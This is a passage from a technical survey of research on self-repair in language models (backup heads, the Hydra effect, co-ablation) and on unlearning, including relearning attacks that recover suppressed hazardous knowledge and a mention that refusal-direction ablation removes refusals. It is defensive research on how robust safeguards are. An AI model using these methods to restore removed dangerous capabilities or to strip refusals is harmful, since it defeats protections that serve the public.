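McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a much larger model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's *direct effect* is the amount its output adds directly to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. Its *total effect* is how much that logit changes when the researchers replace the layer's output and let the change affect later layers.

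For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. This was unexpected, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output. In one example, the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18 with outputs from other prompts. Attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer, while other attention layers hardly changed. This compensation is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when Hercules cut one off.

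Some late MLP layers also responded to the ablation by lowering the logit of the leading answer less than they did in the intact model. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response, and nearly all of that response came from MLPs.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this version of Chinchilla without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that still work without it, but they did not test this.

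Because the repair is partial, ablation still reveals most of the important components. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, if repair reduces a component's apparent effect by 70%, the remaining 30% is usually enough to notice.

### Repair on ordinary text

Names and facts are narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on general text, ablating one attention head at a time in models from several families. They defined it as

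$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but removing them still made predictions worse on average. For the same head, the amount of repair varied widely between tokens, from almost none to more than the head's whole contribution, in which case the model predicted better without the head. An average over many prompts is therefore a poor guide to whether a behaviour will survive on a particular prompt, and for a safeguard, the prompts on which repair fails matter most.

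Part of the repair comes from LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. With S and S′ as the divisors before and after the ablation, and no later component responding, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

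Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The difference of 0.19 is self-repair, equal to 38% of the head's contribution, even though no other component compensated for the head's removal.

Averaged over heads in many layers, LayerNorm made up for about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda offer this figure only as a rough guide. Self-repair also depends on the ablation method. Replacing a head's output with zeros shrank the residual stream especially often, and for one head in a small Pythia model it could raise the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping to predict that token.

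This kind of repair can't restore a refusal once another token scores higher than the refusal token. The final rescaling multiplies every token's score by roughly the same positive factor, so it can change the gap between two scores but not which one is higher.

### When a cancelling component lets go

The late MLP layers in Chinchilla point to another source of apparent repair. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later one, responding to it, subtracts 0.7x. Together they add 0.3x. Removing the early component leaves the later one with nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Because the early component's direct effect was x, 70% of the loss seems to have been repaired, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

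McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toy circuits whose outputs don't change when the first component is removed. In one, a later component always cancels the first, so the output is always zero. In the other, a later component supplies the first component's value whenever the first component fails.

The consequences for a safety feature are very different. Suppose again that a model refuses when its refusal score exceeds 3, and that one source adds 14:

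| Later component | Score, intact | Score without the source | Self-repair | Still refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels 10 while the source is active | 4 | 0 | 10 | No |
| Adds 10 only when the source is missing | 14 | 10 | 10 | Yes |

In both rows, removing the source lowers the score by 4 although the source contributed 14, so self-repair is 10, or 71%. Only the second model has a backup, while refusal in the first is single-sourced and disappears completely.

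Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer account for much of the self-repair at any one time. In one test on Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most, out of 11,008, made up for at least 10% of a head's effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons contribute most varies with the prompt. In a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens tested, so a list of repairing neurons from one set of prompts may be of little use on another.

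### Why backups might exist

The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small may not be specialised backups. Rushing and Nanda observed that they also move names on ordinary text with no heads disabled. They propose that several heads can perform the same task when the residual stream contains a signal that triggers it. Under this proposal, the earliest head performs the task and its output marks the task as done. If a researcher removes that head, the signal remains and triggers a later head.

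Two experiments fit this idea. The backup heads began moving names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Feeding the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium back into its own input made the head contribute less. The idea doesn't cover everything, since heads that do more basic work, such as copying information from the previous token, did not seem to undergo repair.

If primary and backup heads rely on the same signal, a fault in that signal affects them all. Wang and colleagues tested such a fault, though for another reason, by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John hands over the drink. Both names then appeared twice, so repetition no longer identified the wrong one. GPT-2 Small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead did not have this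 effect. The model had eleven heads that could supply a name, but they all depended on the same earlier step to select it.

### Finding a backup that does nothing yet

The usual way to find important components is to score each one in the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that this can fail completely for backups. Their proof builds a small model in which a primary component, a backup b and an irrelevant component n are all active, and whose output is

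$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,\big]\,w$$

Here w is the signal that matters, q is 1 when the primary component is present and 0 when it is removed, and a_b is the activity of the backup, which is normally 1. The irrelevant component has the same activity as the backup but does not appear in the formula.

While the primary is present, q is 1 and the bracket equals 1 whatever the backup does. Ablating b or n alone doesn't change the output, and the output's slope with respect to each is zero. Any score computed from a component's activity, its slope and the effect of ablating it alone must therefore be the same for b and n.

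Once the primary is removed, q is 0 and the bracket equals a_b. The backup now supplies the entire signal, so ablating it reduces the bracket from 1 to 0. Ablating n still has no effect.

Denoising, which copies activations from a normal run into a corrupted one, would find b in this toy model because b is active all along. It could miss a backup that stays inactive until the primary fails, since the normal run would contain no backup activity to copy.

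Conditional co-ablation addresses both cases by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known primary set S. The score for candidate u is the growth in its effect:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

The two δz terms are the changes in the logits when u is ablated, the first with S missing and the second with S present. The function ℰ measures the size of a change, giving more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. A dormant backup scores high because its first term is large and its second is near zero. A component that is equally important in both conditions scores zero.

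A second proof shows that the difference between the two logit changes captures every interaction between u and the removed set, including those that involve many components. Suppose any one of three heads is enough for a behaviour. Removing one or two of them has no effect, so a search through pairs finds nothing. If a researcher first removes two of the heads as the primary set, ablating the third ends the behaviour, and one comparison shows the joint effect of all three. Scoring takes two model evaluations per candidate plus two shared ones, or 284 for the 141 heads left in GPT-2 Small after removing the name movers.

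The researcher must already know the primary set, which is the method's main limitation.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name movers. Removing all three lowered the logit gap on their prompts by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Because the backups already contributed 0.57 before the removal, real backups are not fully dormant. The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to check how well different scores ranked the known backups above other heads. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.

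| Ranking of heads by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect after removing the name movers | 0.941 |
| Growth in effect after removing three other heads | 0.40 |

For the last row, the researchers chose sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage at similar depth. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, so the method depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged. LayerNorm doesn't explain the result either, because holding its divisor fixed raised the AUC to 0.983. The ranking is still imperfect at the top, which matters most because only eight of the 141 heads are backups. Its average precision, a stricter measure, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best intact-model score.

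Gong and colleagues also checked that the heads they found carry out the repair. After removing the name movers, they froze the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so the heads could not respond to the removal. The logit gap fell by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight known backups instead lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation.

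Evidence from other settings is weaker. Across twelve tests covering four mechanisms, the rank correlation between the score and measured repair had the expected sign in eleven but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads selected by the score to a circuit always worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding similar heads, a tougher comparison, in only five.

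### Repair as a standing counterweight

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the intact model already contains components that oppose the main signal, and that ablation only releases that opposition. In their account, no component switches on after a failure, although the word "backup" suggests that one does.

Researchers asked four open chat models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, whether factual statements were true or false. Each statement was paired with one that had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers called the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They then varied the core's signal by degrees instead of deleting it. A dose λ of +1 leaves the core at its normal value, 0 sets it midway between its values for the two paired statements, and −1 gives it the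 value for the opposite statement.

Ordinary ablation can be crude when measured on this scale. Suppose a neuron's activity is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4, so a dose of 0 means setting the neuron to 4. Setting it to zero, as many ablation studies do, corresponds to a dose of −4, which removes the evidence that the statement is true and adds strong evidence that it is false.

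At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later component r, such as a neuron, helped the model reach the right verdict. They did this by giving the component the value it would have on the partner statement and recording how much the verdict weakened. For doses between −1 and +1, the result was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant own_r is the component's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope γ_r is how that contribution changes with the core. A component with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, which contributes more as the core weakens, and one with a positive slope is a *relay*, which passes on the core's signal.

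A counterweight with a constant of 0 and a slope of −1 contributes −1 in the intact model, 0 when the core is neutral, and +1 when the core is reversed. It has no information of its own, but it supports the right verdict in the reversed case because it opposes the core, which then favours the wrong verdict.

Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The researchers fitted a line to each component's response at three doses and tested it at the two doses halfway between them. The typical error was 9% of the component's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A component that stayed at its resting level until the core failed would have produced a bend in its response. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response here, far less than in Rushing and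 Nanda's tests, which used other tasks and measured direct effects.

Evidence also suggests that the opposition exists before any ablation. The alignment between a component's input weights and what the core writes predicts the size of the component's slope fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The same counterweights appear in versions of the models without chat training.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law mainly on true/false verdicts read from a single token, and it breaks down beyond a dose of −1, where responses level off. With only five doses, they could show that the response is smooth but couldn't rule out a gentle curve. They chose the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so 68 of 81 is not an estimate for whole networks. On GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law,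 and all seven were counterweights.

Redundancy depends on whether a component's constant is large enough to sustain the behaviour, so a component with a negative slope can still provide it. For example, a component with a constant of +1 and a slope of −0.5 contributes 0.5 in the intact model and 1 when the core is neutral. It is a counterweight by definition, but it also supports the right answer without the core.

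This makes the two accounts easier to reconcile, since GPT-2 Small's backups may well have been counterweights all along and still be real backups. The heads that Gong and colleagues identified already supported the right name in the intact model, and they supported it more strongly after the removal. A component that only cancels the primary signal would lose its effect once that signal disappeared, so its co-ablation score would be negative. The backup response also grew steadily as the researchers removed more name movers, which fits a graded response that is always active better than it fits a switch.

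### A search that found no backup

Researchers can't find a backup for every behaviour. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 3 4B, predict whether the next noun will be a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a noun like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by one like "storm".

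When the connections between components were ranked by estimated importance, the smallest set that reproduced at least 85% of a model's preference contained between about 2% and 13% of the connections, depending on the model. Disrupting only the top 20 connections reduced the preference to less than 10% of its normal strength in every model, while disrupting any other group of 20 that was tested left at least 58% of it.

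The researchers then deleted each full set and repeated the search on what remained, to detect any dormant connections that became important after the deletion. The best replacement recovered less than 0.05% of the preference. When they deleted only the top 20 connections, the best replacement recovered 2% to 6%.

Punzo and colleagues conclude that the models have no strong, compact backup for this task, but they don't rule out one that is spread over many connections or appears only with different data. The experiment may also have disabled a backup by cutting one of the most important connections, which runs from the input to the first MLP layer. That layer seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers, and a backup may need the same information.

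### From names and facts to refusal

None of these experiments tested refusal. The most relevant to safety tested factual recall, which resembles the retrieval of hazardous knowledge, and judgements of truth, which bear on detecting deception. If a model's knowledge of nerve agents behaves like Chinchilla's knowledge of baseball players, then after a developer disables the layer that retrieves it, another layer will probably restore part of the answer. The developer could then look for components whose effect has grown, remove those too, and repeat until the model can no longer answer.

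There is less reason to expect backups for refusal than for truth. The compensating mechanisms for truth were present before chat training, whereas models learn to refuse mostly during chat training, which is much shorter than the training before it. Models could reuse older mechanisms to refuse, but nobody has shown that these include backups.

Backup heads would also be little help against direction ablation. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer, so if a later head had written the missing signal back along that direction, the ablation would have removed it too. Recovery from steering is a separate question because the intervention continues while the model generates text.

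To show that refusal has a backup, researchers would need to disable its main source and count how many harmful requests the model still refuses. They could then freeze the suspected backup at its normal output, as Gong and colleagues did, and count again. If refusals fall only after the second step, the backup was sustaining them. A self-repair percentage is no substitute for this count, because a model can recover 71% of a lost contribution and still comply with every harmful request.

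## Relearning after unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge or abilities from a model. A developer might use it on a model's knowledge of nerve agents, so that the model can't provide useful help even if someone disables its refusals. Relearning is the return of that knowledge after further training, and it happens quickly with most of the unlearning methods researchers have tested. Training on some of the removed facts also brings back others that are missing from the new training data, so those facts must still have been in the weights.

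Unlearning may have missed spare copies of the knowledge, left the knowledge intact behind a mechanism that suppresses it, or changed the weights too little to destroy it. There is good evidence for suppression and small weight changes, and much less for spare copies.

### Testing whether knowledge is gone

Most unlearning methods use two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains what it should keep. A method called gradient difference trains the model to minimise

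$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

where each L on the right is the model's prediction error on one set. The minus sign makes training increase the error on the forget set, while the second term keeps the error on the retain set low. The number α sets the balance. Another common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's activations on forget-set text towards a random vector and holds its other activations in place. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, classify methods like gradient difference as intended to remove knowledge and RMU as intended only to suppress it.

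Both methods can make a model fail questions about the forget set, but a model may fail questions about things it still knows. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a stricter standard. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should be the same, apart from random variation, whichever year was correct. In symbols,

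$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning method and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They split the forget set at random into two parts, T and V, and unlearn both. Then they retrain the model on T and test it on V. They choose facts that reveal little about one another, such as the dates of different events, so if accuracy on V rises, the model can't have worked out those answers from T.

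They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. Three of their datasets covered knowledge from pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. These were dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark that stands in for knowledge useful in building weapons or attacking computer systems. For each unlearning method they calculated

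$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method tested, including gradient difference and RMU, when unlearning reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. This is far above what guessing would produce. If the original model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly, a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of 36%. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce retain accuracy to 25%, accuracy on the dates was still high after retraining.

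Results differed on the fourth dataset, which paired invented names with random birth years that the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but stayed high after RMU. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so little of this knowledge seems to have survived the first two methods. In a correction to the forum post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger (2024) explains that the first version of the dataset gave some names several birthdays, which had made it look as if these facts survived too. Tests on freshly taught facts may therefore make an unlearning method look better than it is.

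Deeb and Roger also checked whether the test could detect knowledge they knew was there. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the others. Retraining raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

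A model can pass the test while retaining the knowledge. If unlearning hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on T would probably not uncover the facts in V.

### Three explanations

Suppose, as in the earlier refusal example, that a model gives an answer whenever an internal score exceeds 3. Unlearning could silence it in three ways:

| Explanation | Score before unlearning | Score after unlearning | What brings the answer back |
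|---|---|---|---|
| A copy survives | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0 + 2 = 2 | Strengthening the remaining copy |
| An inhibitor hides the knowledge | 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 | Switching off the inhibitor |
| The weights moved too little | 4 | 2.9 | Reversing a small change |

The surviving copy in the first row must be weak or poorly connected to the output. If it were sufficient by itself, the model would keep answering and unlearning would appear to have failed.

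If relearning happens because copies of the unlearned facts survive, a developer who finds and removes those copies should be able to stop it. Surviving copies alone don't explain why training on the facts in T helps the model recall those in V, because each fact would have its own copies to strengthen. For that to happen, the facts would also need a shared route to the output that retraining could reopen.

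An inhibitor suppresses knowledge without erasing it. If one inhibitor covers the whole forget set, training on any part of the set should switch it off and restore knowledge of the whole set. After unlearning, the components that held the knowledge should contribute as much as before, while new components counteract them. Using several inhibitors instead of one should limit how much knowledge returns.

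If unlearning moved the weights too little, they should still be very close to the originals, and retraining should reverse the change. Even training on unrelated material might reverse it. This explanation is compatible with an inhibitor, since a small change in the weights can create one.

### Layered Unlearning

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tests the inhibitor hypothesis by trying to create several inhibitors instead of one. The method divides the forget set into folds and unlearns them in stages. At each stage, the folds not yet unlearned are part of the retain set.

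Their simplest example is a classifier that distinguishes clusters of points on a plane from a scattered background. Some clusters belong to fold A, some to fold B, and the rest to a retain set R. To forget a cluster, the classifier has to label its points as background. Ordinary unlearning does this for A and B together, and could do so with one shared inhibitor. The layered version works as follows:

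1. Unlearn A while retaining B and R. One inhibitor for everything would damage B, so training has to produce an inhibitor specific to A, written I_A.
2. Unlearn A and B together while retaining R. Training now adds either an inhibitor specific to B or a shared one, I_AB.
3. To test the result, relearn B. This switches off whatever suppresses B, but the training data contain nothing that would switch off I_A, so A should stay suppressed.

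| Unlearning | Accuracy on A and B before relearning | Accuracy on A after relearning B | Accuracy on B after relearning A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Layered | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.96 |

Layering protects A from someone who relearns B, but it doesn't protect B from someone who relearns A. A shared inhibitor, I_AB, would explain this asymmetry if the second stage produced one. I_A and I_AB would each be enough to suppress A, so the suppression of A would be redundantly encoded, but only I_AB would suppress B. Relearning A would remove both inhibitors and leave B unsuppressed.

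In this classifier, an inhibitor is a pattern in the weights and has no components of its own. The classifier has a 12-by-12 grid of weights, each responding to points near one location. In a simplified layout with A at the centre and B in a ring around it, the first stage lowered the central weights and raised those around them. That contrast remained after the second stage, so relearning B raised the ring without raising the centre.

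In a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sequences, layering limited recovery in both directions. Accuracy on B after relearning A was 0.78 with ordinary unlearning and 0.53 with layering, and accuracy on A after relearning B fell similarly, from 0.76 to 0.51. Complete forgetting would give about 0.33. When Qian and colleagues moved the layered model's attention circuits into the ordinarily unlearned model, the 0.78 fell to 0.55. Moving the input and output embeddings gave no such protection. The barrier was therefore in the attention circuits, although the researchers don't explain how it works.

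They also applied the method to Zephyr-7B, a chat model, using WMDP questions split into three folds. They used RMU for unlearning at each stage, starting with fold A. Random guessing would score about 0.25.

| Unlearning | Fold relearned | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on A under a stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RMU | B | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Layered RMU | B | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Ordinary RMU | C | 0.43 | 0.50 |
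| Layered RMU | C | 0.26 | 0.36 |

In the standard test, relearning C left the layered model's accuracy on A close to chance. The stronger test, which used a more effective form of retraining, reduced the advantage of layering from 0.10 to 0.04 after relearning B and from 0.17 to 0.14 after relearning C. Layering gave no protection in the reverse direction. Even in the standard test, relearning A raised accuracy on C to 0.50 in the layered model and 0.45 in the ordinary one.

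The barrier also depends on the method used at each stage. With SimNPO, which directly lowers the probability of forget-set text, layering gave weaker but more even protection in both directions.

Layering takes more computation than ordinary unlearning, and each stage needs careful tuning. The model also has to distinguish each fold from every other. Three folds make three pairs and ten make 45, so the method may not scale to many folds.

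### Finding inhibitors inside language models

Qian and colleagues inferred inhibitors mostly from what returned after relearning. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for them directly. They measured each neuron's influence on the answer that the model was supposed to forget by multiplying its activation by a slope:

$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h}$$

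Here h is the neuron's activation and P(y | x) is the probability of answer y to question x. If a neuron's activation is 2 and raising it slightly lowers the probability at a rate of 0.1 per unit, its influence is −0.2, so the neuron makes the answer less likely. Yang and colleagues compared these influences before and after unlearning. Removing knowledge should reduce the positive influences, while adding an inhibitor should create negative ones.

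In the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, most of the tested methods added more negative influence than they removed positive influence. The new inhibiting neurons appeared mainly in the parts of attention heads that determine which tokens a head reads from. These neurons may suppress a fact by breaking the connection between, for example, a person's name and the place where the model uses it to produce an answer.

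The researchers then added a penalty to gradient difference that discourages the growth of negative influence. This is meant to make training reduce positive influence instead of building inhibitors. They unlearned facts about celebrities, retrained the model on 10% of the forget set, and tested it on questions from the other 90% that it had answered incorrectly before retraining. The model recovered 48% of these answers after ordinary gradient difference and 15% after the version with the penalty. Retraining on harmless instructions instead restored 33% and 13%, respectively.

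This is good evidence that inhibitors contribute to relearning, but the penalty's benefit varies. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), an existing method that treats forget-set text as answers to avoid, allowed only 18% recovery in the first test without any penalty. On a second dataset, about fictional authors, the penalty reduced the score after retraining from 45 to 32, still well above the score of 18 before retraining.

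In the same study, ordinary gradient difference reduced positive influence mainly in the last layers, while the penalised version reduced it in many parts of the network. This may mean that knowledge has several sources, and that removing it properly requires changing many places. It doesn't show that the model has spare copies, because each place may hold only part of what the model needs to answer. The measurement could also miss a dormant copy, because it combines activity with slope, and Gong and colleagues proved that such scores can't distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component while the primary source is working.

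### How far the weights move

In a large model, nobody can simply read a fact from the weights. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough for this to be possible. Each had two layers and learned a logical formula of the form

$$(a \wedge b \wedge c \wedge d) \vee (e \wedge f \wedge g \wedge h) \vee \dots$$

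The network should output "true" if every variable in at least one bracketed clause is true. Each clause stands for one piece of knowledge, and the first layer's weights show which neurons detect it.

The researchers erased a clause in three ways. With gradient ascent, they trained the network to make more errors on the clause. With a task vector, they subtracted the change in weights that strengthens the clause. With distillation, they trained a new network with random weights to copy the original, using only data without the clause. They then trained each network further and checked whether it detected at least 80% of the erased clause's examples within 60 rounds.

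| Erasure method | Cosine distance from original weights | Clause returned after training on other clauses only | Clause returned after training on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 46% of runs | 100% |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 83% of runs | 100% |
| Distillation | 0.99–1.01 | 0% | 0% |

A cosine distance of 0 means two sets of weights point in the same direction, and 1 means they are unrelated. Gradient ascent and task vectors hardly changed the direction of the weights, and the erased clause often came back even when the new training data did not include it. The distilled network recovered the clause only when trained on that clause alone.

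Random drift could in principle undo such a small change, so Kodama and colleagues checked which way the weights moved. For each clause and neuron, they compared the change during retraining, d_f, with the change needed to reverse the erasure, d_0. They calculated how much of d_f lay along the same line as d_0:

$$\text{parallel fraction} = \frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert d_f \rVert}$$

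Training on unrelated clauses gave averages between 0.96 and 1.00 after task-vector erasure and between 0.77 and 0.99 after gradient ascent. A random change would average about 0.3 to 0.4 for these clause sizes. Retraining therefore moved the weights back along the path of the erasure. One likely reason is that clauses share parts of their encoding, so restoring those parts for one clause also restores them for another. These results are the clearest evidence that unlearning can fail by moving the weights too little, though language models are far more complicated than these networks.

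The direction of the change matters as well as its size. In language models, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that activations on the forget set vary a great deal along a few dominant directions and only slightly along many minor ones. Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. From a simplified model of training, the researchers derived the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction k:

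$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T_r}$$

where σ_k² is the variance along the direction, T_r the number of retraining steps and c a constant. If the exponent is −3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is −0.03 and the same retraining reverses only 3%.

Minor-component unlearning uses this difference by removing the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. On the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, where the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.6%, adding it to RMU reduced accuracy after relearning only from 54.6% to 53.9%. It helped more when combined with a technique that filters dominant directions out of each weight update. The best method using this filter scored 37.2% after relearning, and adding minor-component unlearning lowered this to 31.6%.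 Removing the same number of random directions instead gave 37.6%, so the benefit came from removing the dominant ones.

Many examples in a forget set share the same dominant directions. If unlearning works mainly along those directions, retraining on a few facts will tend to undo it for all the facts in the set, much as the shared-inhibitor hypothesis predicts.

An erased fact can also become more accessible without any retraining. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) used an editing method to erase the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris from small language models, and then erased facts about the Colosseum and insulin. In Qwen2-0.5B, the error on the Eiffel Tower answer was originally 0.05 nats (a probability of about 95% per token). It rose to 8.91 (0.01%) after the fact was erased, then fell to 4.85 (0.8%) after the other two edits. The link had partly returned, but the model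 was still very unlikely to give the answer. The error also fell in Qwen3-0.6B, from 13.20 to 9.88. The third model, TinyLlama, was already poor at recalling the fact before the edits. These results are a reason to retest a model after each edit, but they are weak evidence about why knowledge returns, because the experiment used only one set of six facts and was not repeated with different random seeds.

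### Forgotten answers in the hidden states

Unlearning can also stop a model from outputting information that its inner layers still represent. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at each layer to produce answers from the activations, using 80% of the forget set for training and the rest for testing. One question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, Llama 2 7B answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28, three layers before the last, gave the correct answer, 2005.

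On three benchmarks, probes recovered substantial information that no longer appeared in the models' answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that activations can contain information about the answer without affecting the output. Only the differences between logits affect a model's output, so a direction in the activations that raises every token's logit equally doesn't change the output, however much it reveals about the answer.

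Surviving copies, an inhibitor in a late layer and a small change in the weights could all leave answers readable in this way, so probing can't distinguish between these explanations. Successful probes at several layers don't imply several copies either, because the residual stream can carry one signal through all of them. A probe can also learn to guess the answers. One benchmark has 400 questions about only 20 fictional authors, so the probe may have trained on other questions about the same author. Comparing it with a probe on a model that never learned the answers would show how much of its accuracy comes from guessing.

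Reisizadeh and colleagues then trained models to defeat such probes during unlearning. On a benchmark of news articles, verbatim recall after relearning was 26.8, compared with 39.5 for the best existing method. Recall of facts fell less, from 49.5 to 45.3. On the fictional authors, the method did no better than NPO after relearning, with both at 20.4. Information that a probe can read seems to account for some relearning but far from all of it.

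### Distilling into fresh weights

An unlearned model can behave almost exactly like one that never had the knowledge, yet relearn it much faster than the other model learns it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed this with small language models of 100 million parameters. One model was trained on English and Korean text, and a second, the oracle, was trained only on English. The researchers then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages until the difference was close to zero.

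Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost completely. Yet when the researchers trained it and the oracle on Korean, it learned much faster than the oracle did. A third model, which had also been trained to copy the oracle but started from random weights, learned Korean at about the oracle's pace. This model and the bilingual one had nearly identical outputs before relearning, so the bilingual model's faster relearning must have come from something left in its old weights. The same thing happened with models that had to unlearn multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

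This is why distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one helps prevent relearning. The fresh model learns from the unlearned model's outputs, which reveal little of the suppressed knowledge, and inherits none of its weights. Whatever survived in the old weights is left behind, whether it was a spare copy, knowledge blocked by an inhibitor or a slightly damaged original. Developers can use this method without knowing why relearning happens, but its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

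In practice there is no oracle, so Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning methods and then distilled the resulting models. The distilled models relearned much more slowly than the unlearned ones, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained from the start on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the initial unlearning was worse, as with RMU in the arithmetic test. RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on the skills it should keep and 6.8% on those it should lose, while the best method gave 80% and 1.3%.

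Distilling into entirely random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets the fraction of each old weight to discard. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, the model keeps 40% of each old weight and adds a small amount of noise. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

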